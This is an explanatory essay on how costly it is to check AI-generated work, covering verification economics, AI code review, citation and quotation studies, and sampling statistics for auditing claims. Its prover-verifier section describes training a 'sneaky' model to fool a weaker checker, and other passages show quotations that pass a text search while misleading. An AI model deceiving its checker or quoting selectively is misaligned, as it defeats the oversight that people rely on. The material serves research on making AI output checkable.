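Suppose a check accepts every valid candidate and 1 percent of the invalid ones. If a tenth of the candidates are valid, about 8 percent of the accepted results are invalid. If only one candidate in a hundred is valid, about half of the accepted results are invalid. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap. As the system runs out of easy discoveries, valid candidates become rarer, so keeping the accepted results equally reliable requires a stricter check, which usually takes more work.

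### Do better models widen the gap?

The most detailed argument that they do comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of having an AI agent do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. In simplified notation, the two costs are

cost to automate = H / (K × A)

cost to verify = w × t / S.

In the first formula, H is the complexity of the task, K the available computing power, and A the available knowledge, both public and private. In the second, w is an expert's pay, S the expert's experience, and t the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right, which can be milliseconds for an error in a program or years for a venture capital investment. More experienced experts work faster but also charge more, so hiring them does not necessarily make verification cheaper.

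Agents take over a task when they can do it for less than a person's wage. People verify the result if verification is worth more to them than it costs. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks worth automating minus the share worth verifying. They expect it to widen because computing power keeps growing while human time does not. Companies would then have an incentive to use work that nobody has verified.

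They also expect the number of people who can verify results to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer experts later. Existing experts also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. They warn that using AI to verify AI gives false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

The gap widens largely because of how the formulas are defined. Computing power appears only in the formula for the cost to automate, so doubling it halves that cost and leaves the cost to verify unchanged. The paper also counts any check that a machine can perform, such as running a standard test on a program, as execution rather than verification. If a program can reliably compare claims with their sources, that task therefore stops counting as verification, and the cost to verify does not fall. The formulas describe only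 the checking that still needs a person, and they can't show how much of it there will be.

The measurability gap is also an imperfect measure of unverified work. Suppose agents can do 60 percent of tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to verify 40 percent. The gap is 20 points, but the share of tasks that agents do and nobody can afford to verify could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, depending on how much the two groups of tasks overlap. The paper calculates this overlap separately, as the "verifiable share", which is more useful here.

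Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts the opposite, that AI will also make checking much easier. Each document would come with a checklist showing that several language models had confirmed its facts, logic and originality. Mathematicians and programmers already do something similar with proof checkers and automatic tests. Cunningham suggests that language models may even be better at refereeing papers than at writing them, in which case progress in AI would narrow the gap in effort between checking and writing.

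This argument comes from a short blog post with two quick mathematical sketches and no measurements. One sketch describes how AI can make checking harder. Readers have long used polish as a rough sign of quality, since careful authors tend to write well. Once language models let anyone produce polished text easily, polish is a much weaker sign of quality, and readers have to examine the content or rely on the author's reputation. In the other sketch, someone has several ideas and can put effort into finding out how good each one is. The less effort checking takes, the more worthwhile it is to have many ideas. Easier checking could therefore lead people to generate more ideas, and the total effort spent on checking might rise even as each check takes less.

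Cunningham also refers to an earlier argument that reputation will matter less for properties that depend on human judgment, which are cheap to verify, and more for properties that depend on facts about the world, which are expensive to verify. Whether a source supports a claim is close to the first kind of property, while whether the claim is true is the second kind, so the argument fits the prices above.

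The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different costs. If the price of running language models fell tenfold, writing the 300-claim report would cost $0.21 instead of $2.13, and checking it with DeepFact-Eval would cost $35 instead of $348. Checking would still cost about 160 times as much as writing, because both use the same kind of model. Expert checking would still cost about $3,800, so it would go from about 1,800 times the cost of writing to about 18,000 times.

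The outcome then depends on how much human work programs can replace. Huang and colleagues estimated this by replaying their audit with fewer reviews of cases where the AI agents disagreed with the experts' labels.

| Share of disagreements reviewed | Accuracy on test claims after the last round |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | 76.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 85.3 percent |
| 75 percent | 89.5 percent |
| 100 percent | 90.9 percent |

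Reviewing only three quarters of the disagreements would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Huang and colleagues also had AI agents do the reviewing. In every pairing, when one agent decided between its own verdict and another agent's, the result was more accurate than the other agent alone. This is evidence that having one AI check another can help. But errors that both agents share would remain, and the first experiment started from the experts' labels, so neither result shows how well the process would work without people.

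### What happened when programmers doubled their output

Software development offers some evidence of what organizations do when output grows faster than their capacity to check it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which others review before the changes are added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI.

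Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because more people were also submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company handed much of the checking to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | After |
|---|---|---|
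| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39 percent | about 21 percent |
| Automated review | about 19 percent | about 84 percent |

If these percentages cover the same period as the 3.1-fold growth in output, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Much of the extra human review was light. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

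The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. If the company had started accepting many more bad changes, reverts would probably have become more common. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The study does not show that the missing human review was unnecessary. Reverts catch only problems that someone notices and decides to undo, so they miss many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. Some faults surface long after a change, and the study ended in the month output reached its target. He and colleagues also estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether these fixes repaired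 old defects or new ones introduced by AI.

The increase may also have had causes other than AI, because developers chose when to start using it. The more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Recorded spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The cost of producing code at this company did not fall towards zero, because people used the tools much more heavily.

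*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, suggests that growing output leads companies to adopt AI review. In the study, 89 percent of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid, so automated review also creates some human work. At OpenAI, a model reviews every internal pull request. Trębacz reports that more than 80 percent of developers' reactions to these reviews are positive, but that some developers have begun to rely on the AI reviewer to verify their code. The reviewer and the AI that writes code are part of the same model, Codex, so they may miss the same errors.

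Software is only partly comparable to citations because it has other safeguards. Programmers run automatic tests, and a bad change may crash a program or annoy its users. An unsupported claim in a report can go unnoticed until someone opens the source. If research agents doubled the number of reports and people checked each one less carefully, the number of corrections could be low because people were missing errors.

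## Can documents be written so that they are cheaper to check?

A writer can make a document easier to check by quoting the exact sentence that supports each claim or pointing to it. A program can then easily confirm that quoted words appear in the source. It can't confirm that the quote supports the whole claim, and in a 2026 test of medical answers, the quotes often didn't. Researchers have also trained models to write solutions that weaker checkers can follow, and one proposal is for scientists to publish a map of each paper's argument.

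### Citing a sentence instead of a document

When a citation points to a 40-page report, the reader has to find the relevant sentences. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to cite specific sentences. The researchers numbered every sentence in a long document, and the models cited a sentence number or range after each statement. Earlier systems cited fixed blocks of text, which often began or ended in the middle of a sentence.

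To create training examples, a language model wrote a question about a long document and answered it. A program then found 128-token blocks of the document that resembled the answer. The model cited the relevant blocks and narrowed each citation to the relevant sentences. The researchers discarded examples with too few citations, which left 44,600 examples.

The better LongCite model scored 72.0 for citation quality (the harmonic mean of recall and precision), while GPT-4o, which was also the judge, scored 65.6. The LongCite model's cited passages averaged 85 tokens, and GPT-4o's averaged 220, or about six sentences. Length matters because a model could get high recall and precision by citing the whole document for every statement. Citing can also make a model's answers less correct if it has not been trained to cite. GPT-4o's answers scored 78.2 out of 100 for correctness without citations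 and 69.4 with them.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual order by selecting passages from the sources before writing. The system groups these passages into a plan, with one group per sentence, then writes each sentence from its group and cites those passages. The paper compares this with the ALCE method, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes.

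| Task | Citations point to | Time to check | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 47 seconds | 89.3 percent |
| Summaries | Chosen passages | 22 seconds | 79.9 percent |
| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 59 seconds | 87.6 percent |
| Answers to questions | Chosen passages | 35 seconds | 94.4 percent |

Checking took about 50 percent less time for summaries and 40 percent less for answers. Support was lower for summaries partly because the test was stricter, since a short passage is less likely than a whole document to contain every detail. Of 109 sentences that failed, about 42 percent had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited passage or in the next one. The model still had access to the surrounding text while writing, and it sometimes used details from outside the passage it had selected.

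Choosing the evidence first should also reduce post-rationalization, where a model answers from memory and then finds a source that supports the answer. But the system calls the model several times, so it is slower and costs more to run.

### Quotations that a program copies

A model that retypes a quotation may change a word. It is safer for the model to give only the quotation's position in the source and for a program to copy the text. Simon Willison, a software developer, traces this idea to Matt Yeung, who called it deterministic quoting.

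Anthropic offers developers a feature for citing source documents. According to its announcement, the software splits the documents developers supply into sentences, and Claude cites those sentences in its answer. According to the documentation, *Citations*, every citation is guaranteed to point to a real place in those documents, and developers do not pay output prices for the quoted text.

The guarantee does not cover claims without a citation. In an example where Claude extracts fields from a document, Anthropic advises developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the software guarantees neither. A valid position also does not show that the sentence there supports the claim.

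### How often is an exact quotation enough?

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often models support medical claims with exact quotations. The sources were four US guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each of 74 sections of these guidelines, a language model wrote a factual question, a question about an invented patient, and a question about how to discuss the topic with a patient, for a total of 222 questions.

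Fourteen models from six companies answered the questions. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first selected the guideline sections, and the researchers gave every model the same sections so that differences in search ability would not affect the comparison. They told the models to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

A program compared every quotation with the cited section. It accepted quotations that matched exactly, differed only in formatting such as capital letters and dashes, or used an ellipsis to skip words. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged whether the accepted quotations supported every point of the claim.

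| Model | Claims with a quotation | Quotations that match exactly | Quotations accepted | Claims fully supported by accepted quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 percent | 96.7 percent | 99.1 percent | 78.3 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 percent | 94.3 percent | 97.4 percent | 75.6 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 percent | 100.0 percent | 100.0 percent | 73.5 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5 percent | 93.0 percent | 99.2 percent | 72.0 percent |
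| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 percent | 98.9 percent | 99.7 percent | 66.8 percent |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 percent | 88.5 percent | 94.5 percent | 60.3 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.5 percent | 94.6 percent | 98.8 percent | 59.2 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 percent | 99.5 percent | 100.0 percent | 37.1 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 percent | 96.9 percent | 98.9 percent | 36.4 percent |
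| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 percent | 90.0 percent | 97.6 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 percent | 97.4 percent | 99.1 percent | 33.1 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 percent | 44.8 percent | 69.0 percent | 24.9 percent |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 percent | 61.7 percent | 78.8 percent | 21.1 percent |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 percent | 55.8 percent | 66.2 percent | 13.2 percent |

The bottom three models often left out quotations or misquoted. The other eleven quoted accurately, but their quotations often covered only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the dose and purpose but not the starting week.

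The guidelines can support claims that score low here. When a language model searched the supplied sections for the missing details, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 85.1 percent. The higher figure may be too high, because no second judge confirmed that the extra passages completed the claims. A program confirmed only that the passages were in the guidelines.

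The instruction to keep quotations short probably lowered the scores too. When the researchers instead asked for quotations that supported every point, the share of quoted claims with full support rose 11 percentage points on average, and the quotations became 27 percent longer. GPT-5 mini did best, with 88.6 percent of all its claims fully supported. Claude Opus 5 reached 54.0 percent, but it had scored about 43 percent in two repeat runs with the original instruction, so part of its gain may be chance.

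Longer sentences are harder to support with a short quotation, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4. But even among claims under 25 words that had an accepted quotation, 59 percent of those written by Claude Opus 5 were fully supported, compared with 81 percent of those written by GPT-5.4.

The percentages also depend on which model is the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed well with two of the researchers on 70 examples (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). With Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, the share of GPT-5.4's quoted claims rated as fully supported fell from 77 to 64 percent. Under both judges, quotes were accurate much more often than they were sufficient to support the claim.

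### An exact quotation that misleads

The clinical study separates work that a program can do almost for free from work that still needs judgment.

| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Are the quoted words in the source? | A text search |
| Do they support every part of the claim? | Judgment, using the claim and the quotation |
| Does the rest of the source change their meaning? | Judgment, using the surrounding text or the whole source |

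The text search approved 645 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims, but the judge found full support for only 244 of them. The search is still worth running because it catches invented quotations and leaves the judge much less to read than a whole guideline.

The third question is the hardest to make quick to answer. Suppose an article contains these two sentences: "Nurses who napped made 30 percent fewer medication errors. The difference disappeared after the second week." A report claims that nurses who napped made 30 percent fewer medication errors and quotes the first sentence exactly. The text search finds the quotation. A judge who sees only the claim and the quotation, as in the clinical study, will also approve it. A reader who opens the article will see at once that the difference didn't last, but quotations are meant to save readers from opening the article.

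An ellipsis can reverse a source's meaning. If the source says "Night-shift naps did not reduce medication errors", the quotation "Night-shift naps did … reduce medication errors" would pass the study's text search, because both fragments appear in the right order. Quotations with ellipses were rare in the study, at about 2 percent or less for every model except GPT-4.1 mini, and a program could send all of them to a person to check.

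Showing the sentences before and after each quotation would catch the problem in the example about naps. At about 37 tokens per sentence, this would lengthen an average LongCite citation from 85 to about 160 tokens, which is still very little to read. The extra sentences would not help if the qualification were in a footnote or ten pages later. A checker could search the whole source for anything that limits the quoted sentence, but that would require much of the reading that the quotation was supposed to save.

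The clinical study cannot show how often exact quotations mislead in this way, because its judge never saw the surrounding text.

### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, trained a large model (the prover) to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a much smaller, weaker model (the verifier) could check. They also trained the prover to deceive the verifier. The problems had known answers, and the verifier scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

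The prover had two roles. In both, it tried to write solutions that the verifier would accept, but the helpful role called for correct solutions and the sneaky role for wrong ones. Each round began by training the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so that it learned to detect the latest misleading solutions. The prover then trained against the new verifier.

If V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions, the prover's reward was

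- V′ if V′ was positive and the solution fitted the role (correct if helpful, wrong if sneaky)
- −V′ if V′ was positive and the solution did not fit the role
- −1 if V′ was zero or negative.

Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them (completeness), and no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution (soundness). Real models only approach this ideal.

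The researchers then had 75 people judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When the model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. When it was trained with the game, people became faster and more accurate with each round. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which solved fewer problems.

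The paper also reports that people got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions as training went on. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the solutions from earlier training rounds first, so tiredness could explain some of the decline.

Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss the paper calls a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the checkable model's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct. The results also depended on the verifier's size, measured by training compute. Training worked with a verifier a thousandth the size of the prover but became unstable with one a tenth that size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions became hard to follow.

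Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the checker. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver got 57.0 percent of problems right, and the rewritten solutions, which had to keep the solver's answer, got 56.9 percent. A single model trained with a version of the original game got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its solution. They did not test the rewritten solutions with people, so it is uncertain whether they were easier for people to check.

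This would be difficult to apply to cited reports. Math problems have answer keys, but training on reports would require reliable labels for whether each source supports each claim, and existing labels contain many mistakes. If the verifier saw only quotations, the helpful prover could also learn to leave qualifications out of them, because claims look better supported that way. To prevent this, the labels would have to come from people who had read the sources.

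### Asking authors to do more of the work

The position paper *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, May 2026) proposes that scientists publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, so that reviewers don't have to work out the structure of its argument from the prose. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough work to discourage many bad ones. AI has removed most of that work but has not made checking comparably easier.

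A blueprint is a diagram that links claims to the evidence and assumptions behind them. For the article about naps, one box might contain the claim that naps reduce errors, with links from the trial's results and from the assumption that all wards reported errors the same way. A reviewer could attach a "risk" box and write in it that the effect disappeared after two weeks, and the author would have to respond or change the claim's status. Simple rules can automatically flag some problems, such as a claim marked as supported that has no linked evidence.

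The idea comes from a tool for mathematicians who translate long proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The tool divides a proof into small statements that different people can work on separately. Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so a person or an AI system still has to judge whether each piece of evidence supports its claim.

Ma discusses several objections to blueprints. A blueprint does little to help reviewers judge whether a paper is new and important, or check results that can be checked only by repeating the experiment. An author can hide the hardest part of an argument inside one vague box. Interpretive fields such as ethnography may not fit the format, and a standard diagram could favor one reading of an argument over others. Journals might also demand blueprints from authors without saving reviewers much time.

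The most serious objection is that AI can produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Ma replies that false claims would be easier to challenge if each had its own box and links. This is a good argument that blueprints would make checking easier, but they wouldn't restore the old deterrent. Ma expects AI agents to do much of the work on blueprints, which would help both honest authors and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers).

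Even for honest authors, the benefit depends on how many people check the paper. If a blueprint took five hours to make and saved each reader 15 minutes, 20 readers would have to use it to save as much time as it took to make. Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves time. The paper suggests measuring how long blueprints take to make, and comparing how many errors reviewers find with a blueprint and with an ordinary paper.

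## How many claims need to be checked?

Checking about a hundred randomly chosen claims is enough to estimate roughly what share of a report's claims are unsupported, even if the report is very long. Finding every unsupported claim requires checking the whole report, and finding one particular error requires checking nearly all of it.

The table shows how many claims the reviewer must check to reach each aim with 95 percent confidence. It assumes that 10 percent of the claims are unsupported and that the reviewer picks claims at random without repeats and makes no mistakes.

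| Claims in the report | Estimate the error rate to within 5 points | Catch at least one error | Catch one particular error | Catch every error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 25 | 95 | 100 |
| 300 | 95 | 28 | 285 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 122 | 29 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 137 | 29 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The second column uses a standard formula that Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives for surveys of animal disease. If N is the number of claims, p the expected share that is unsupported and e the margin of error, the sample size for 95 percent confidence is

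n = 1.96² N p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)e² + 1.96² p(1 − p)).

As N grows, this approaches 1.96² p(1 − p)/e², which does not depend on N. For the values in the table, the sample never needs to exceed 139 claims. The error rate and the margin affect the sample size much more than the document's length does. Estimating a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 checks in a very long document. A reviewer who cannot guess the rate can assume 50 percent, which gives the largest sample, 385 claims for a margin of 5 percentage points.

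The length of a report matters when a single error, such as a wrong drug dose, would be decisive. A random sample of n of the report's N claims has an n/N chance of including that error, so a reviewer who recognizes every error they check must check 95 percent of the claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. The formula for finding infected trees in *Assessing delimiting strategies to identify the infested zones of quarantine plant pests* gives the same answer when one tree in N is infected and the test is perfect. If the reviewer recognizes only 60 percent of the errors they check, reading the whole report once gives a 60 percent chance of finding the error. It would take four independent readings to raise the chance above 95 percent, and readers who find the same claims difficult are not independent.

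### Catching at least one error

A reviewer may only want to know whether a report contains any errors, for example to decide whether to send it back. If a share p of the claims is unsupported and the reviewer's hit rate is h, each random check catches an error with probability ph. The chance that n checks catch nothing is (1 − ph)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ph).

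With a perfect reviewer, h is 1 and the formula becomes n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Share of claims unsupported | Checks needed, perfect reviewer | Checks needed, hit rate of 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 49 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 99 |
| 2 percent | 149 | 249 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,992 |

A hit rate of 60 percent is realistic, since the DeepFact experts caught between about half and three quarters of the planted errors. The formula overstates the work for short reports, because each supported claim the reviewer checks raises the share of unsupported claims among those left. In a report with 100 claims, 5 of them unsupported, a reviewer who catches every error needs 45 checks instead of the 59 the formula gives.

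### When the sample contains no errors

The same calculation shows what a clean sample means. If n perfect checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below

3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 60 clean checks the 95 percent upper limit is about 5 percent, and after 300 it is about 1 percent. With a hit rate h, the limit becomes 3/(hn), so 100 clean checks by a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors again give a limit of about 5 percent.

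Drug safety researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The figure is an upper limit. Someone who checks 20 claims and finds no errors can rule out an error rate much above 15 percent, but the true rate may be far lower.

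*An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) ran into this problem when it tested language models on life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental impact. Reviewers found no invented citations from several of the models, but the sample was so small that the paper could only put the rate below roughly 10 percent. The paper suggests that testing for a rate H takes at least 1/H citations. That minimum is too low for much confidence, because if a model invents 10 percent of its citations, a sample of ten will contain no invented ones about 35 percent of the time. Putting the rate below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 30 citations, with none invented.

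### Errors that come in clusters

Clustered errors, such as several wrong claims about one misread article, don't affect the calculations above if the reviewer draws claims at random from the whole report. They do if the reviewer saves time by checking all the claims from a few sources.

Suppose a report makes 300 claims, ten from each of 30 sources, and 15 of the claims are unsupported. A reviewer who checks 60 random claims and judges each one correctly has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one unsupported claim, however they are spread across the sources, but has to open about 27 sources. The same reviewer could instead check 60 claims by picking six sources at random and checking every claim from them, but the chance falls to 37 percent if all 15 unsupported claims come from two sources.

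Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of claims checked per source and ρ measures how alike claims from the same source are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). A sample of n claims is worth about n/D independent ones. With ten claims per source and a ρ of 1, D is 10, and the 60 claims are worth only six. Stevenson gives the example of a survey of donated cooking stoves that visits all 75 households in each chosen village. With a ρ of 0.2, D is 15.8, so even a moderate likeness between neighbours makes a large difference.

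Clustering also matters when people draw conclusions about an AI system from a few of its reports. Huang and colleagues treated each of their 15 reports as an independent unit when they tested whether their results could be due to chance. Their 621 claims, about 41 per report, would carry about as much information as 120 independent claims if ρ were 0.1.

Missed errors can cluster too. A reviewer who misunderstands an article may accept every wrong claim about it, in which case the 99 checks in the table would be too few.

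### Checking important and doubtful claims first

With random sampling, reviewers spend much of their time on claims that are trivial or almost certainly right. Risk-based sampling favors claims that are more likely to be wrong or would do more damage if they were. Veterinary authorities use this method to look for disease. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, on a disease of deer, works through a case in which 1 percent of the animals are infected and one group has five times the risk of the rest. A 40 percent chance of detecting the disease requires 17 samples if 80 percent of them come from that group, but 50 if only 10 percent do.

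Huang and colleagues chose the claims for their experts in a similar way. They rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5. A claim scores 5 if the report's main conclusion depends on it, 3 if it gives useful secondary evidence, and 1 if it is irrelevant. They then set a quota for each level, for example 40 percent of the sample for level 5, 35 percent for level 4, 20 percent for level 3, 5 percent for level 2 and none for level 1. Within each level, claims that an automatic checker had flagged were more likely to be selected.

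Reviewing a larger share of the claims that a checker flags finds more errors per hour but distorts the error rate. Suppose a checker flags 60 of a report's 300 claims. Half of the flagged claims are unsupported, as are 6 of the other 240, so the true error rate is 36 in 300, or 12 percent. A reviewer who makes no mistakes checks 40 claims from each group and finds 20 errors among the flagged claims and one among the others. The error rate in the sample is 21 in 80, or 26 percent, more than twice the true rate.

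The reviewer can correct this by weighting each group by its share of the report:

0.2 × 50 percent + 0.8 × 2.5 percent = 12 percent.

The corrected estimate depends heavily on the unflagged group. One more error there would raise it by two points, compared with half a point for one more among the flagged claims. Weighting also can't account for claims that had no chance of selection, such as those at level 1 in the example quotas.

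The same distortion probably affects the DeepFact study's rate of about 27 percent for ordinary claims, so the rate in the full reports was probably lower.

### Correcting a checker with a few human verdicts

The share of claims that a program flags is a poor estimate of the error rate, but Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct it with a few human verdicts. The program judges a large collection of reports, people judge a small random sample of the claims, and the sample shows how far the program's rate is off. The idea comes from survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. The corrected rate is

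(share flagged in the whole collection) − (share flagged in the sample − share unsupported in the sample).

For example, a program flags 25 percent of 10,000 claims. Reviewers and the program then both check the same 200 other claims, chosen at random from the same reports.

| | Reviewers: unsupported | Reviewers: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 36 | 8 |
| Program accepts | 4 | 152 |

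The program flagged 44 of the 200 claims (22 percent), while the reviewers found 40 unsupported (20 percent). It therefore flagged 2 points too many, and the corrected rate for the collection is 25 − 2, or 23 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²_d/n + σ²_f/N),

where n is the number of human verdicts and N the number of claims that only the program judged. σ²_d is the variance of the difference between the program's verdict and the reviewer's, counting a flag as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and σ²_f is the variance of the program's verdicts. In this example, the margin is 3.5 points. The human verdicts alone would give 20 percent with a margin of 5.5 points, and reducing that margin to 3.5 would take about 500 human verdicts instead of 200.

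Running the program on more claims after this hardly reduces the margin. Even with an unlimited number of claims, it would only fall to 3.4 points, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the 200 human verdicts.

The program in this example has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, better than the checkers described earlier. With GauntletScore's rates of 77.5 and 17.5 percent, the margin would be 5.9 points, slightly worse than without the program. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for σ²_d: the share of claims on which the program and the reviewer disagree, minus the square of the program's bias. If errors are rare, false alarms alone can make that disagreement larger than the variation in the human verdicts.

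*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the program's verdicts a weight λ, normally between 0 and 1. A λ of 0 ignores the program, and a λ of 1 gives the original method. The estimate becomes

λ × (share flagged in the collection) + (share unsupported in the sample − λ × share flagged in the sample).

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, even if the program is biased, and that a well-chosen λ never makes the estimate less precise than one based on the human verdicts alone. For a program with GauntletScore's rates, the best λ in this example is about 0.45, which gives a margin of 4.7 points.

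*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with risk-based sampling. People judge more of the claims where the programs' predictions are least certain, and the results are then reweighted so that the estimate stays correct on average.

All these methods assume that the human verdicts are right. If 23 percent of the claims were unsupported but the reviewers caught only 60 percent of them and raised no false alarms, the corrected rate would be about 14 percent, no matter how good the program was. The sample also has to come from the same kind of reports as the rest, and the developers must not have trained the program on it.

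### Accepting a claim after enough small checks

The methods so far fix the number of checks in advance. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead let a reviewer continue until there is enough evidence to accept an AI system's claim. Their example is the claim that an AI-written conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer first lists all J requirements the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each correctly performed check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it, whatever the AI answers.

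An evidence score M starts at 1. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, here 1 − 1/J, and let c be the lowest chance that the organizer performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies M by 1/q̄. The organizer accepts the claim when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. With a δ of 5 percent, M has to reach 20. The organizer rejects the claim if any check fails or if the time for checking runs out first.

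The first guarantee limits the acceptance of false claims:

P(accept, if the claim is false) ≤ δ.

This holds even if the AI is dishonest and adapts its answers to earlier questions. If the claim is false, M does not grow on average, because the chance of falling to zero at least cancels out the gain from passing. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The organizer can therefore look at the score after every check without weakening the guarantee.

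The second guarantee concerns true claims and requires an honest AI. If the AI gives an adequate answer in round m with probability at least a_m, the organizer performs the check correctly with probability at least c_m, and K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold in time, then

P(accept, if the claim is true) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

Every factor is at most 1, so an extra check can lower this figure but never raise it. A true claim must pass every round, and one careless comparison can cause it to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with checks that miss a false claim at most 20 percent of the time. They assume that the organizer has a 98.5 percent chance of performing the first check correctly, that this chance falls by 0.1 percentage points per round as the organizer tires, and that the AI always answers adequately. The table gives the two limits calculated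 from these assumptions.

| Checks, all of which must pass | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 percent | 98.5 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 percent | 96.9 percent |
| 5 | 0.04 percent | 91.8 percent |
| 11 | under 0.001 percent | 80.1 percent |
| 12 | under 0.001 percent | 78.0 percent |

A review needs between two and eleven checks to accept at most 10 percent of false claims and at least 80 percent of true ones.

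A long list of requirements may have no suitable number of checks. With 100 requirements and a 90 percent chance of performing each check correctly, the organizer needs 332 passed checks to reach a δ of 5 percent. (The earlier formula gives the same number for an error rate of 1 percent and a hit rate of 90 percent.) If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the AI's answers, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions don't count toward the guarantee. In both cases, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is practically zero. To raise it to 80 percent with purely random checks, the organizer would have to perform more than 99.9 percent of them correctly.

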